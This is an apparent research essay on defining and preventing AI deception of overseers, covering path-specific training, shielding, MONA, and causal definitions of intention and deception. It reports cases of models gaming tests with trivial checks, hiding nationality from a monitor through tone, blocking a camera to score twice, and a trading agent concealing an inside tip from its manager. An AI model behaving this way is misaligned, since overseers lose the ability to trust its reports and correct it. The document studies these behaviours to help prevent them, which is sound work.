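In the second game, the receiver bets on a number, 0, 1 or 2, that only the sender can see. The sender is usually rewarded when the receiver bets correctly, but one time in ten it gets more reward if the receiver bets on the next number up. The receiver still does best by trusting the sender's reports, so the sender gets the most reward by lying in those rare cases. Path-specific training removes the sender's influence over the bet. That influence is the sender's only source of reward, so the sender learns nothing.

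Sahbane and colleagues compare this with a filter, which they call *shielding*. Training starts with a policy known to be honest. Whenever training finds a policy with a higher reward, a program checks whether the sender would deceive the receiver in any setting. Deceiving roughly means intentionally bringing about the receiver's decision while the receiver holds a false belief that the sender does not share. If the program finds no deception, the new policy replaces the old one. In both games, the filter led to the best honest policy.

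The approval example is like the betting game. Suppose we train the truth-rewarded adviser with a path-specific objective and take silence as the default. Silence leads to approval, so training scores every report as if the overseer had approved the plan. The adviser scores 1 if the plan is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Its average score is 0.8 however it reports, so it has no reason to be informative. Changing the default doesn't help. If the default were a truthful report, every report would score 1, including false ones.

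The approval-rewarded adviser scores 1 for every report, so it no longer has a reason to call unsafe plans safe, but it has no reason to warn about them either. Both advisers are now indifferent to what they report. If an adviser picked at random between "safe", "unsafe" and silence, an overseer who kept to the usual rule would make the right decision 60% of the time, compared with 80% with no adviser. The overseer's belief is unstable in Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's sense because an overseer who follows that rule accepts meaningless warnings as well as honest ones.

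An extra reward that does not depend on the overseer's decision would fix this. Suppose the approval-rewarded adviser also earned 0.1 whenever its report matched the facts. In ordinary training it would still call unsafe plans safe, because approval is worth more. If training held the decision fixed, only the 0.1 would depend on what the adviser said, so it would learn to report truthfully. But someone would have to check its reports against the facts during training, which may be impossible if the adviser knows much more than anyone else.

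The filter has the same problem. If the approval-rewarded adviser starts out truthful, the filter will stop it from switching to always saying "safe", and the adviser will keep earning 0.8 instead of 1. To do this, the filter must know whether each plan is safe and what the overseer believes about it. Sahbane and colleagues could supply this information because they wrote the rules of the betting game, which has only six settings. They acknowledge that checking every setting may be intractable in realistic problems, and that the method needs a safe policy to start from. They also held the receiver's policy fixed. The comparison shows that a designer can remove deception without removing communication, at least when the designer knows everything about the game.

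### Removing only the incentives that lie in the future

MONA, the training method that replaces later rewards with an overseer's estimate of an action's usefulness, cuts the graph in a different place. In each state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets high reward in an undesired way that takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. The adviser in the approval example makes only one report about one plan, so MONA doesn't change how it is trained. Suppose instead that the adviser first writes the checklist the overseer will use, and then reports on the plan. Ordinary training could teach it to write an easy checklist because that makes later approval more likely. Under MONA, the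 reward for the checklist depends only on what the overseer thinks of it when it is written.

Farquhar and colleagues ran almost this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Another language model was asked to rate the tests' correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

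In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model stopped mentioning nationality and conveyed it through tone instead. For a Welsh applicant, it described a tiny gap between income and expenses as a favourable debt ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it described the same figures as a cause for concern. Changing the nationality labels made this model's decisions much worse, which confirmed that it was using them. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

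The loan result matters for oversight because the model's first step was to write a summary for a later decision-maker, in this case itself. When Farquhar and colleagues used a separate, frozen decision-maker and based approval of the summary on the resulting decision, the slanted summaries came back, even though training was still short-sighted. Approval has to depend on whether the action looks sensible to the overseer beforehand. If it depends on the outcome, the agent can again earn reward through consequences the overseer doesn't understand.

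In a third environment, a small grid world, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode, but it can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's released data, that the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

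Those figures are for an approver with perfect foresight. Heath also tried approvers that had to learn from examples what good behaviour looks like. With the best of these, the agent again did no hacking, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This result may be weak evidence about imperfect overseers, because Heath's agents trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, and mostly failed for lack of training.

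David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, accepts in an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, that an agent can still seek approval by bad means within a single step. He argues that a single step gives a model fewer ways to trick people, so single-step hacks should be easier to notice and fix. This is plausible for agents that act over hundreds of steps, but less reassuring for an adviser, whose single step may be a long argument for approving something.

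Filan also objects that if the rater had judged only correctness, easy and thorough tests would have earned the same reward, and MONA would not have favoured the thorough ones. Lindner agrees that the rater probably valued thoroughness somewhat, and replies that human overseers would too. They don't need to recognise a scheme, as long as its first step looks slightly odd to them and earns slightly less reward than honest work. This reply depends on the same being true when the agent is better than the overseer at making things look good. Filan raises a related objection from Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that an overseer who approves actions by imagining their consequences will reward actions whose consequences seem good when imagined but are actually bad.

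MONA also limits the advice people can get from a stronger system, because the agent does not learn plans whose merits the overseer can't foresee, even if they are excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder. An overseer can usually recognise more good plans than it could invent, so MONA may still allow strongly superhuman performance. But an adviser that found a plan like AlphaGo's move would earn approval for it only if it could explain why the plan was good.

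### Explaining something hard

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thinks indifference fails when an AI has to explain things. He considers an AI that gives people relevant information without optimising for what they end up wanting or deciding. He likes much about this approach and says it fits the ordinary idea of manipulation well, but he rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to work out true and important things, especially about how to make AI safe, and explain them to people.

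Byrnes argues that an AI with no stake in what we believe after a discussion would be incomprehensible and unhelpful. He wants an AI that behaves like a "disagreeable nerd" who is determined that we should understand. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused, tries to correct the confusion, and tries another way if that fails. But choosing explanations by whether they work means optimising for what the listener believes. Since people's beliefs affect what they want, it also means optimising for something connected with their desires.

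The betting game is a simple version of the problem. The sender only had to name a number, and a sender with nothing to gain from being understood failed even at that. Explaining a new idea is much harder, because almost everything one could say about it would not help the listener understand it.

Textbooks can explain hard things because the people who wrote them cared whether readers understood and tried their explanations on students, so they aren't a counterexample to Byrnes's argument. Similarly, a language model that imitates good teachers can explain calculus clearly with no incentive to make anyone understand it. But Byrnes's claim is about new and unintuitive ideas, for which there are no good teachers to imitate. He also restricts it to the kind of AI he studies, which is built on principles like those of the human brain, and declines to say whether it holds for language models.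 Within those limits the argument seems strong to me, though nobody has tested it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a compromise in which the AI optimises for people's full understanding of the evidence and arguments, but not for their verdict. If someone understood a powerful argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to change their mind. In causal terms, this splits the overseer's belief into two nodes, understanding and verdict. The adviser's reward depends on the understanding node, and the path-specific method removes any path through the verdict node.

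The split makes no difference in the approval example, because the adviser sends a single word and gives no argument to understand. It would matter for an adviser that gives reasons. Suppose a plan has three simple benefits that each take three minutes to explain, and one subtle flaw that takes nine. The overseer has ten minutes. An adviser that gets a reward of 1 for each point the overseer understands will explain the three benefits and leave out the flaw. Everything it says is true and well understood, and it has no incentive to get the plan approved, but the overseer will probably approve an unsafe plan. This again shows that an adviser with no incentive to influence the verdict can still influence it as a side effect.

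The designer could give the flaw more weight because it is more important. This need not bring the incentive back, since the weights can be fixed in advance and do not depend on what this overseer decides. But a point is important to a decision to the extent that it ought to change the decision, so whoever sets the weights already needs a fair idea of the right verdict. Testing whether the overseer has understood is another problem. Someone can understand the case for a plan and reasonably reject it, but someone who claims to follow every step of a proof and still denies the theorem has probably missed something. So the closer an argument is to a proof, the harder it is to reward understanding without also rewarding agreement.

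Another commenter would let the AI influence beliefs in certain permitted ways, which would often be short-sighted. For example, if asked about a safety policy, the AI could help people understand the considerations, but it could not choose its words to affect what they later do. It could also volunteer a worry if it did so openly and with arguments a human could follow. This proposal keeps much of what Byrnes wants from an explainer, and it would rule out an adviser that explains one plan badly to get another approved. Like MONA, it offers less protection on the question the AI was asked, because the AI may still search for whatever wording produces the belief it is aiming at.

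A third commenter objects to Byrnes's example of the determined explainer. A sincere conspiracy theorist also wants us to understand, notices where we are confused and looks for better ways to put things. The conspiracy theorist has the same incentive to influence our beliefs as the explainer and may be equally honest. Only one of them is right, but a listener who could tell which would have had less need of the explanation.

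## Intention: which outcomes the system acted to bring about

An adviser can have an incentive to change the overseer's mind and still choose its words for some other reason. Definitions of intention try to identify that reason. Researchers have adapted the definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) for AI systems. It starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome.

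Their own examples show that this simple test needs revising. In one, a surgeon removes part of a lung to save a cancer patient, and the patient dies. The surgeon would not have operated if the operation had no bearing on the patient's survival, so the test wrongly implies that the surgeon intended the death. In another, Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and either death would be reason enough for him to act. He plants a bomb at the table where they are about to have lunch. He would plant it even if it could hurt only one of them, whichever one that was, so the test implies that he intended neither death.

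Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention in two steps. An agent *intends to affect* a set of variables if some other action would be at least as good for the agent once those variables were guaranteed to take the values its chosen action gives them, and no smaller set would make this so. Louis would lose interest in the bomb only if both people were going to die anyway, so he intends to affect whether each of them dies. The agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of such a variable if the action might produce that value and could not produce a better one. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, and living is the better result, so the surgeon intends the patient to live.

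What an agent intends can depend on the *reference set*, the alternative actions its choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who is offered two equally well-paid jobs and takes the one that would impress his girlfriend instead of the one that would please his parents. Compared with not working, he intends to earn money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

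Ward and colleagues find two faults in the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. In their example, a recommender earns reward while a user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the recommender but outside its influence. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends this outcome because nothing better is possible. It does not intend the ordinary watching that it chose its content to produce, because that is only second best.

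Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, also finds the requirement too strict, since an outcome can be good enough to act for without being the best. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly concede this, noting that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the top prize and might be happy with a smaller one.

### Outcomes that would remove the reason to act

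Ward and colleagues drop the requirement. In their simplest example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the insurance money, because he would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows it will burn.

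People often act for several reasons at once. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she also ends up receiving the charity's newsletter. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating leaves her 3 better off. If she were certain to get one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would leave her only 2 better off, so she would still donate. If she were certain to get two, keeping it would leave her 4 better off, so she would not donate.

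The definition therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would together remove the reason to act, when no smaller part of that set would do so. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so Alice intends each of them. She does not intend the newsletter, because any set that removes her reason to act with the newsletter also does so without it.

The last refinement is that, because of chance, an agent can intend an outcome in some settings and not in others. For example, a spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lead submarines into minefields, which lie to the east in some settings and to the west in others. Occasionally a signal does not arrive, and the submarine picks a direction at random and hits the mines. The spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever signal the spy had sent.

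To state the definition formally, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows and $\hat\pi$ a reference policy. Choose a set of variables $Y$, and for each of them a set of settings. Call the collection of these sets $W$. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable $O$ in setting $e$ if $O$ is in $Y$, $e$ is among the settings chosen for $O$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,U\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\!\left[\,U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right],$$

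while no proper subset of $Y$, or of any of the chosen sets of settings, satisfies the inequality.

The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility under its actual policy. The right-hand side is its expected utility under the reference policy if each variable in $Y$ took, in its chosen settings, the value that the actual policy would have given it. In all other settings, the variable responds to the reference policy. If the inequality holds, fixing those outcomes would make the reference policy at least as good as the actual one. The minimality condition leaves only the outcomes needed for the inequality to hold.

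It also corrects the result for the sleeping user. If both policies lead to the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there changes nothing, so minimality excludes that setting. Ward and colleagues use this argument to prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that its decision actually causes, in the world as the agent represents it. The recommender therefore intends for the user to watch, which it causes, but not for the user to sleep.

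A system intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were certain. Likewise, an adviser that seeks approval by influencing what its overseer believes intends the overseer to hold that belief.

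What counts as a means depends on the variables in the graph, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a version of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where hitting one man stops it before it can kill five other people. This person intends the collision but not the man's death if the graph has a separate node for each, but intends the death too if a single node represents both. Similarly, an adviser that says "safe" to get approval needs the overseer to believe that the plan is safe but gains nothing from the belief being false, so it would not intend the falsity if the graph had a separate node for it. Definitions of deception therefore add falsity as a further condition.

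Lawyers call Bob's case direct intent, and Ashton argues that the law also needs a broader concept. For example, a plane's owner might put a bomb on board to collect the insurance, without wanting the passengers to die. English law can treat the deaths as intended if the deaths were virtually certain and the owner knew it. Ashton formalises this as *oblique intent*, which covers a side effect if its probability is above some threshold, either given the action alone or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of going off, because if the owner gets the money, the passengers will have died.

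Oblique intent would apply to the adviser that earns reward for each point the overseer understands, and so explains a plan's three simple benefits but leaves out its subtle flaw. The adviser does not directly intend approval, but approval is the predictable result. However, an honest adviser's predictable side effects would also count as obliquely intended. In Ashton's example, even the bomber's failure to go shopping counts, so an overseer would need a separate way to decide which side effects matter.

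### What the two advisers intend

The approval-rewarded adviser always reports "safe" and earns 1. The reference policy is honest reporting, under which the overseer would reject the unsafe plans and the adviser would earn 0.8. If the overseer were going to approve unsafe plans whatever the adviser said, honest reporting would earn $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$, as much as always saying "safe", so the inequality holds.

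The overseer already approves safe plans, so fixing approval only for those plans would leave honest reporting at 0.8. The adviser therefore intends approval only when the plan is unsafe. It also intends the overseer to believe that the unsafe plan is safe, because fixing that belief would secure approval.

So far the definition gives the answer one would want, but other reference policies give other answers.

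| Adviser | Reference policy | What the reference policy would earn | Decision the adviser intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rewarded | Honest reporting | 0.8 | Approval of unsafe plans |
| Approval-rewarded | Silence | 1 | None |
| Approval-rewarded | Always "unsafe" | 0 | Approval of all plans |
| Truth-rewarded | Silence | 0.8 | Rejection of unsafe plans |
| Truth-rewarded | Always "unsafe" | 0.2 | Approval of safe plans |

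Compared with silence, only the honest adviser intends to change the overseer's mind. The dishonest adviser, which is rewarded for approval, would earn 1 by staying silent, because silence leads to approval. The inequality therefore holds with no outcomes fixed (the empty set), and this adviser intends nothing. The honest adviser, which is rewarded for truth, would lose 0.2 by staying silent, because the overseer would approve the unsafe plans. It therefore intends the overseer to believe that those plans are unsafe and to reject them.

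This is awkward, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find doing nothing a natural reference in many cases. The result also depends on how the overseer treats silence. If only 40% of plans were safe, an overseer who trusted the adviser would reject a plan when the adviser was silent. An adviser rewarded for approval would then get no reward for staying silent, so it would intend the approval of every plan, safe or unsafe.

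Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also suggest including what society regards as the moral choice among the alternatives an action is compared with. They imagine someone who saves George from death instead of saving both Tom and Jim, because saving them would ruin a new pair of shoes. If saving George is compared only with doing nothing, this person intends only to save George. Adding the option of saving Tom and Jim shows that the person also intends to spare the shoes.

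Honest reporting is the obvious moral alternative to compare with an adviser's action. Under this comparison, even an approval-rewarded adviser that never says anything intends the approval of unsafe plans, because it also earns 0.2 more than it would by reporting honestly. This result requires honest reporting to be the only alternative in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with the best alternative in the set, so if the set also includes silence, the adviser no longer counts as intending the approval.

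Honest reporting is easy to define when the adviser sends a single word, but much harder when the adviser has to choose among hundreds of true statements about a plan. Whoever picks the reference policy must then decide how a good adviser would have presented the case, which is a large part of deciding what counts as conviction.

We also can't clear an adviser by showing that it doesn't intend to change beliefs. The truth-rewarded adviser already reports honestly, so we have to compare it with some less useful policy. Under that comparison, it intends to change the overseer's beliefs, as does any adviser that speaks because it wants the overseer to get the decision right.

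The causal graph can't distinguish the two advisers either. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, and both advisers have the path the test requires. Intention still differs from such an incentive because it concerns the policy the agent actually follows, which need not be optimal, rather than every optimal policy.

### Testing for intention from outside

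The formal definition uses the agent's own utility and its own model of the world, and nobody can simply read these off a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a causal model of the real environment, and let $\Gamma$ give the policy that the system would follow in each altered version of it. The system *behaviourally intends* an outcome if fixing the outcome changes the policy,

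$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}}),$$

with the same minimality condition as before.

The two versions agree under two assumptions. The system must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it follows a best policy under every possible intervention. It must also choose its actual policy over the reference policy only when the actual policy performs strictly better.

To see why the two definitions agree, suppose that fixing some outcomes at the values the actual policy produces makes the system switch to the reference policy. The actual policy still earns what it did before, because those outcomes have not changed for it. Since the system always chooses a best policy, the reference policy must now earn at least as much as the actual policy, which is the inequality in the first definition. Conversely, if the inequality holds, an optimal system has to switch when the reference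 policy is better, and the second assumption makes it switch when the two are equal.

This second assumption matters in the approval example. Suppose we tell the approval-rewarded adviser that the overseer has already approved an unsafe plan and will not reconsider, so lying now earns no more reward than honesty. If the adviser starts telling the truth, we can infer that it had been lying to get approval. If it keeps saying "safe" out of habit, the test finds no intention, even though its reward and earlier reports are the same as in the first case. Many overseers would like an honest adviser that would keep warning about a plan even after they had rejected it, and the test also finds that this adviser has no intention to change anyone's mind.

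Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent, which had trained with the coin in many places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so this agent intended to get the coin.

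Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, by changing its prompts. When a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help.

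In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

In the last test, the behavioural definition gives the wrong result if applied naively. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the definition, this refusal implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

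Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have understood all along, and the new sentence led it to prioritise being harmless over being helpful. In that case, they think it may have intended to teach the user.

A sentence in a prompt does more than fix an outcome. It also gives the system information and may change how the system interprets the conversation, so it is not an intervention in the formal sense. The ambulance test has the same weakness, though its result is easier to believe.

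### Concealment when the listener already knows

Shkolnikov tested intention-like behaviour more carefully on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The experiments measured the probabilities a model assigned to a truthful and a deceptive answer before it gave either, to avoid reading too much into a single lie, since models usually pick their words partly at random. In one test with an equipment log, the model sometimes answered yes-or-no questions falsely even when it had given the true answer a higher probability.

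Asking a model afterwards what it had in mind is no more reliable. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have held different choices. But when asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt had assigned them a secret choice, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

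The main experiment adapts an earlier scenario in which a trading system called Alpha receives an inside tip, trades on it and then answers questions from its manager, Amy. In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the origin of the trade. In the other, she has already seen the tip. Alpha's answer does not affect the profit. When Amy had not seen the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she had.

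These averages don't show the large effect of wording. Some questions were phrased so that answering "yes" meant admitting the tip, and others so that answering "no" did.

| | Average increase | "Yes" admits the tip | "No" admits the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 33 points | 59 points | 8 points |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 13 points | 25 points | 1 point |

There is always an increase, but an evaluator who used only the second kind of question would have found almost none in Qwen.

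This nearly tests intention, because it changes whether the report can affect what Amy believes. But it does so by having her already know about the tip. To test whether Alpha conceals the tip to keep her ignorant, one would instead ensure that she stays ignorant whatever the report says, and check whether the concealment stops. When she already knows, concealment is pointless, but she would also spot the lie at once, and a model might avoid it for that reason alone. A follow-up came closer to the right comparison by including cases where Amy would never read the report, but it was inconclusive. The first run failed its checks that the models had understood the situation, and the second did not show that a change in Amy's belief explained the effect.

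Shkolnikov also looked for the objective behind the concealment. Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns made concealment more likely. If Alpha were pursuing returns, this effect should have reversed when concealment cost money. The effect shrank from 12 points to 3 in Gemma and from 9 to 4 in Qwen, but remained positive. But the models did not reliably pass check questions about which answer would cost money, so this result shows little about whether they were pursuing returns.

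Another experiment compared two prompts. Both gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip, but only one explained how to do it, by attributing the trade to public analysis. Adding this strategy raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the objective and circumstances alone did not have the same effect. Even when the prompt supplied neither an objective nor a strategy, the models could have learned concealment from their training data. Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments shows where the deceptive objective came from.

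For an overseer, this gap may matter less than it seems. Ward and colleagues' definition doesn't mention where an agent's objective comes from, and Shkolnikov's definition of deceit allows it to come from outside the system. An adviser is still steering the overseer if it misleads them because its prompt gave it a reason to. The origin matters when we want to correct the adviser, because a developer can remove a bad instruction from a prompt much more easily than a habit learned in training.

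### Attributing intentions to language models

Inferring intention from behaviour is hard for any system, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why it is harder for language models than for animals. We can often infer an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually assume that animals want things like food and safety, and work out what they believe from what they do, but we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. The most convincing evidence of deceit is an action that contradicts what the agent has said, and we can't get that evidence from a plain conversation, where the model only talks.

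The same work distinguishes deception as a reflex from deception as a strategy. A dog that whines at the door because it wants to play makes its owner believe it needs the toilet. The dog may be trying to create that belief, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, the loan model that got past a monitor by describing applicants of some nationalities more critically may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have learned a habit of describing them that way.

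The behavioural definition does not reliably separate reflexes from strategies. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it can apply to a very broad range of systems that adapt to changes in their environment. A thermostat, for example, would qualify as intending to warm a room because it stops heating when the room is already warm. They say the definition is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, but they give no threshold.

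Role-play adds to the uncertainty, because Alpha and Amy are both characters. A model that conceals the tip may be trying to deceive a manager, or it may be writing a story for a user it does not expect to fool. When *Difficulties* gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the part of a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it narrated its own posture and expression, like a passage from a novel. Asking it to stop role-playing nearly always brought it back to its usual identity in prompts of this kind. But when a system prompt told it that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise. *Difficulties* suggests that it may have come to believe the claim, in which case it was mistaken about its identity, not lying.

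Newer evidence about beliefs is more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision that depended on it. They tested whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers it had not been fitted to.

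For the most capable models, the method predicted these answers well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also worked on question types and subject areas that were not used to fit it. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less consistent, and their decisions depended more on how the question was framed.

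This weakens the objection that language models have no stable beliefs for a definition to refer to, at least for capable models answering yes-or-no questions. It is weaker evidence about intentions, because many of the prompts told the model which errors to avoid or what a bet would pay, so the experimenters supplied the desires. The tasks also gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, and a model's stated probabilities would be least trustworthy when it had such a reason. Beliefs also changed as models reasoned. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which chain of reasoning the model happened to produce. An adviser's belief may therefore be specific to one conversation rather than held by the model in general.

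Some researchers infer intention from patterns of error. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, reason that a model trying only to be correct should do equally well on equally hard questions, whichever answer is right. They treat uneven performance on such questions as a sign of a hidden objective, but not as enough to confirm deception. Shkolnikov objects that one kind of question may simply be harder for a model to represent, and that the test doesn't show any benefit from misleading the user. The objection seems right, because the test never varies what the false answer would achieve.

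Lack of ability can also hide an intention. For example, an adviser's clumsy attempt to win approval may look the same as no attempt. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail consistently at a task because it is incompetent rather than because it lacks the goal. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with probes that try to read the agent's beliefs and plans from its internal activity.

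Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either method can settle what a system intends. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system. This is a serious objection to treating intention as a hidden fact, but it matters less to an overseer deciding how far to trust an adviser. If assuming that the adviser wants approval predicts its reports better than assuming that it wants to be accurate, the overseer has good reason to discount what it says about the next plan.

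## Deception: causing a false belief in a structural causal game

Honest and dishonest advisers alike intend to change what the overseer believes, so a definition of deception needs more than intention. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, add two conditions about belief. In the version that Sahbane and colleagues used for their filter, a sender deceives a receiver about a proposition $\phi$ if

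- the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision,
- the receiver believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false, and
- the sender does not believe $\phi$.

Intention is used here in its causal sense, so it is always relative to a reference policy. The definition of deception adds the concept of belief, which has to apply to neural networks as well as people.

### Belief as behaviour

Under this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. To check this, we add an arrow to the graph so that the agent can see whether $\phi$ is true, and work out what it would then do. Writing $D$ for its actual decision in a given setting, the agent believes $\phi$ in that setting if

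$$D = D_{\phi\,\text{true}} \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\phi\,\text{true}} \neq D_{\phi\,\text{false}},$$

where the subscripts show what the agent has observed.

For example, an overseer believes that a plan is safe if they approve it, would also approve it after seeing that it was safe, and would reject it after seeing that it was unsafe. Philosophers usually call this attitude acceptance and distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour. Using it also lets them avoid the dispute about whether AI systems have minds.

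### The war game

The main example is the game from the filtering experiment, in which a signaller defends or retreats and the opponent cannot see the signaller's strength. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack, plus 1 for matching its action to its strength. The opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. It gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise.

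| Signaller | Action | Opponent | Signaller earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.9) | Defend | Holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Strong (0.9) | Retreat | Attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Weak (0.1) | Defend | Holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Weak (0.1) | Retreat | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

The signaller does best by always defending, so the opponent learns nothing from seeing it defend. Holding back earns the opponent 0.9 on average and attacking would earn 0.1, so it holds back. Its policy of attacking if the signaller retreats doesn't lower its payoff, because the signaller never retreats. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, so this pair of policies is a *Nash equilibrium*.

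Now suppose the signaller is weak, and let $\phi$ be the proposition that it is strong.

The reference policy for intention is the honest one, which defends only when the signaller is strong. This policy earns 2.8 on average, 0.1 less than always defending. If the opponent held back from weak signallers anyway, honesty would earn $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 3 = 3$, and the signaller would have no reason to bluff. The signaller therefore intends the opponent to hold back when the signaller is weak.

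The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The opponent therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The signaller would defend whatever it had observed, so its action does not respond to $\phi$ and it does not believe $\phi$. (Sahbane and colleagues name the wrong proposition at this step, checking that the signaller does not believe it is *weak*.) All the conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the opponent.

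This verdict is open to doubt, because the opponent need not be mistaken about anything. In the equilibrium, the opponent's policy is the best reply to what the signaller really does. An opponent who knew that the signaller always defends would put the probability of strength at exactly 0.9 and hold back. One time in ten, the signaller would be weak and holding back would turn out to be the wrong choice. The definition counts the opponent as deceived in those cases, because an opponent acting on a probability of 0.9 behaves just like one who is certain that the signaller is strong. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all-or-nothing may be less precise than measuring it by degree.

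### Hard cases

Because deception requires that the sender not believe $\phi$, a sender who is sincerely wrong does not deceive. Ward and colleagues imagine a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate. The umpire mistakenly sees a ball as in and calls it in. The umpire has intentionally caused the player's false belief, but would have called the ball out if it had looked out, and so believes the call. The same is true of an adviser whose safety test occasionally fails.

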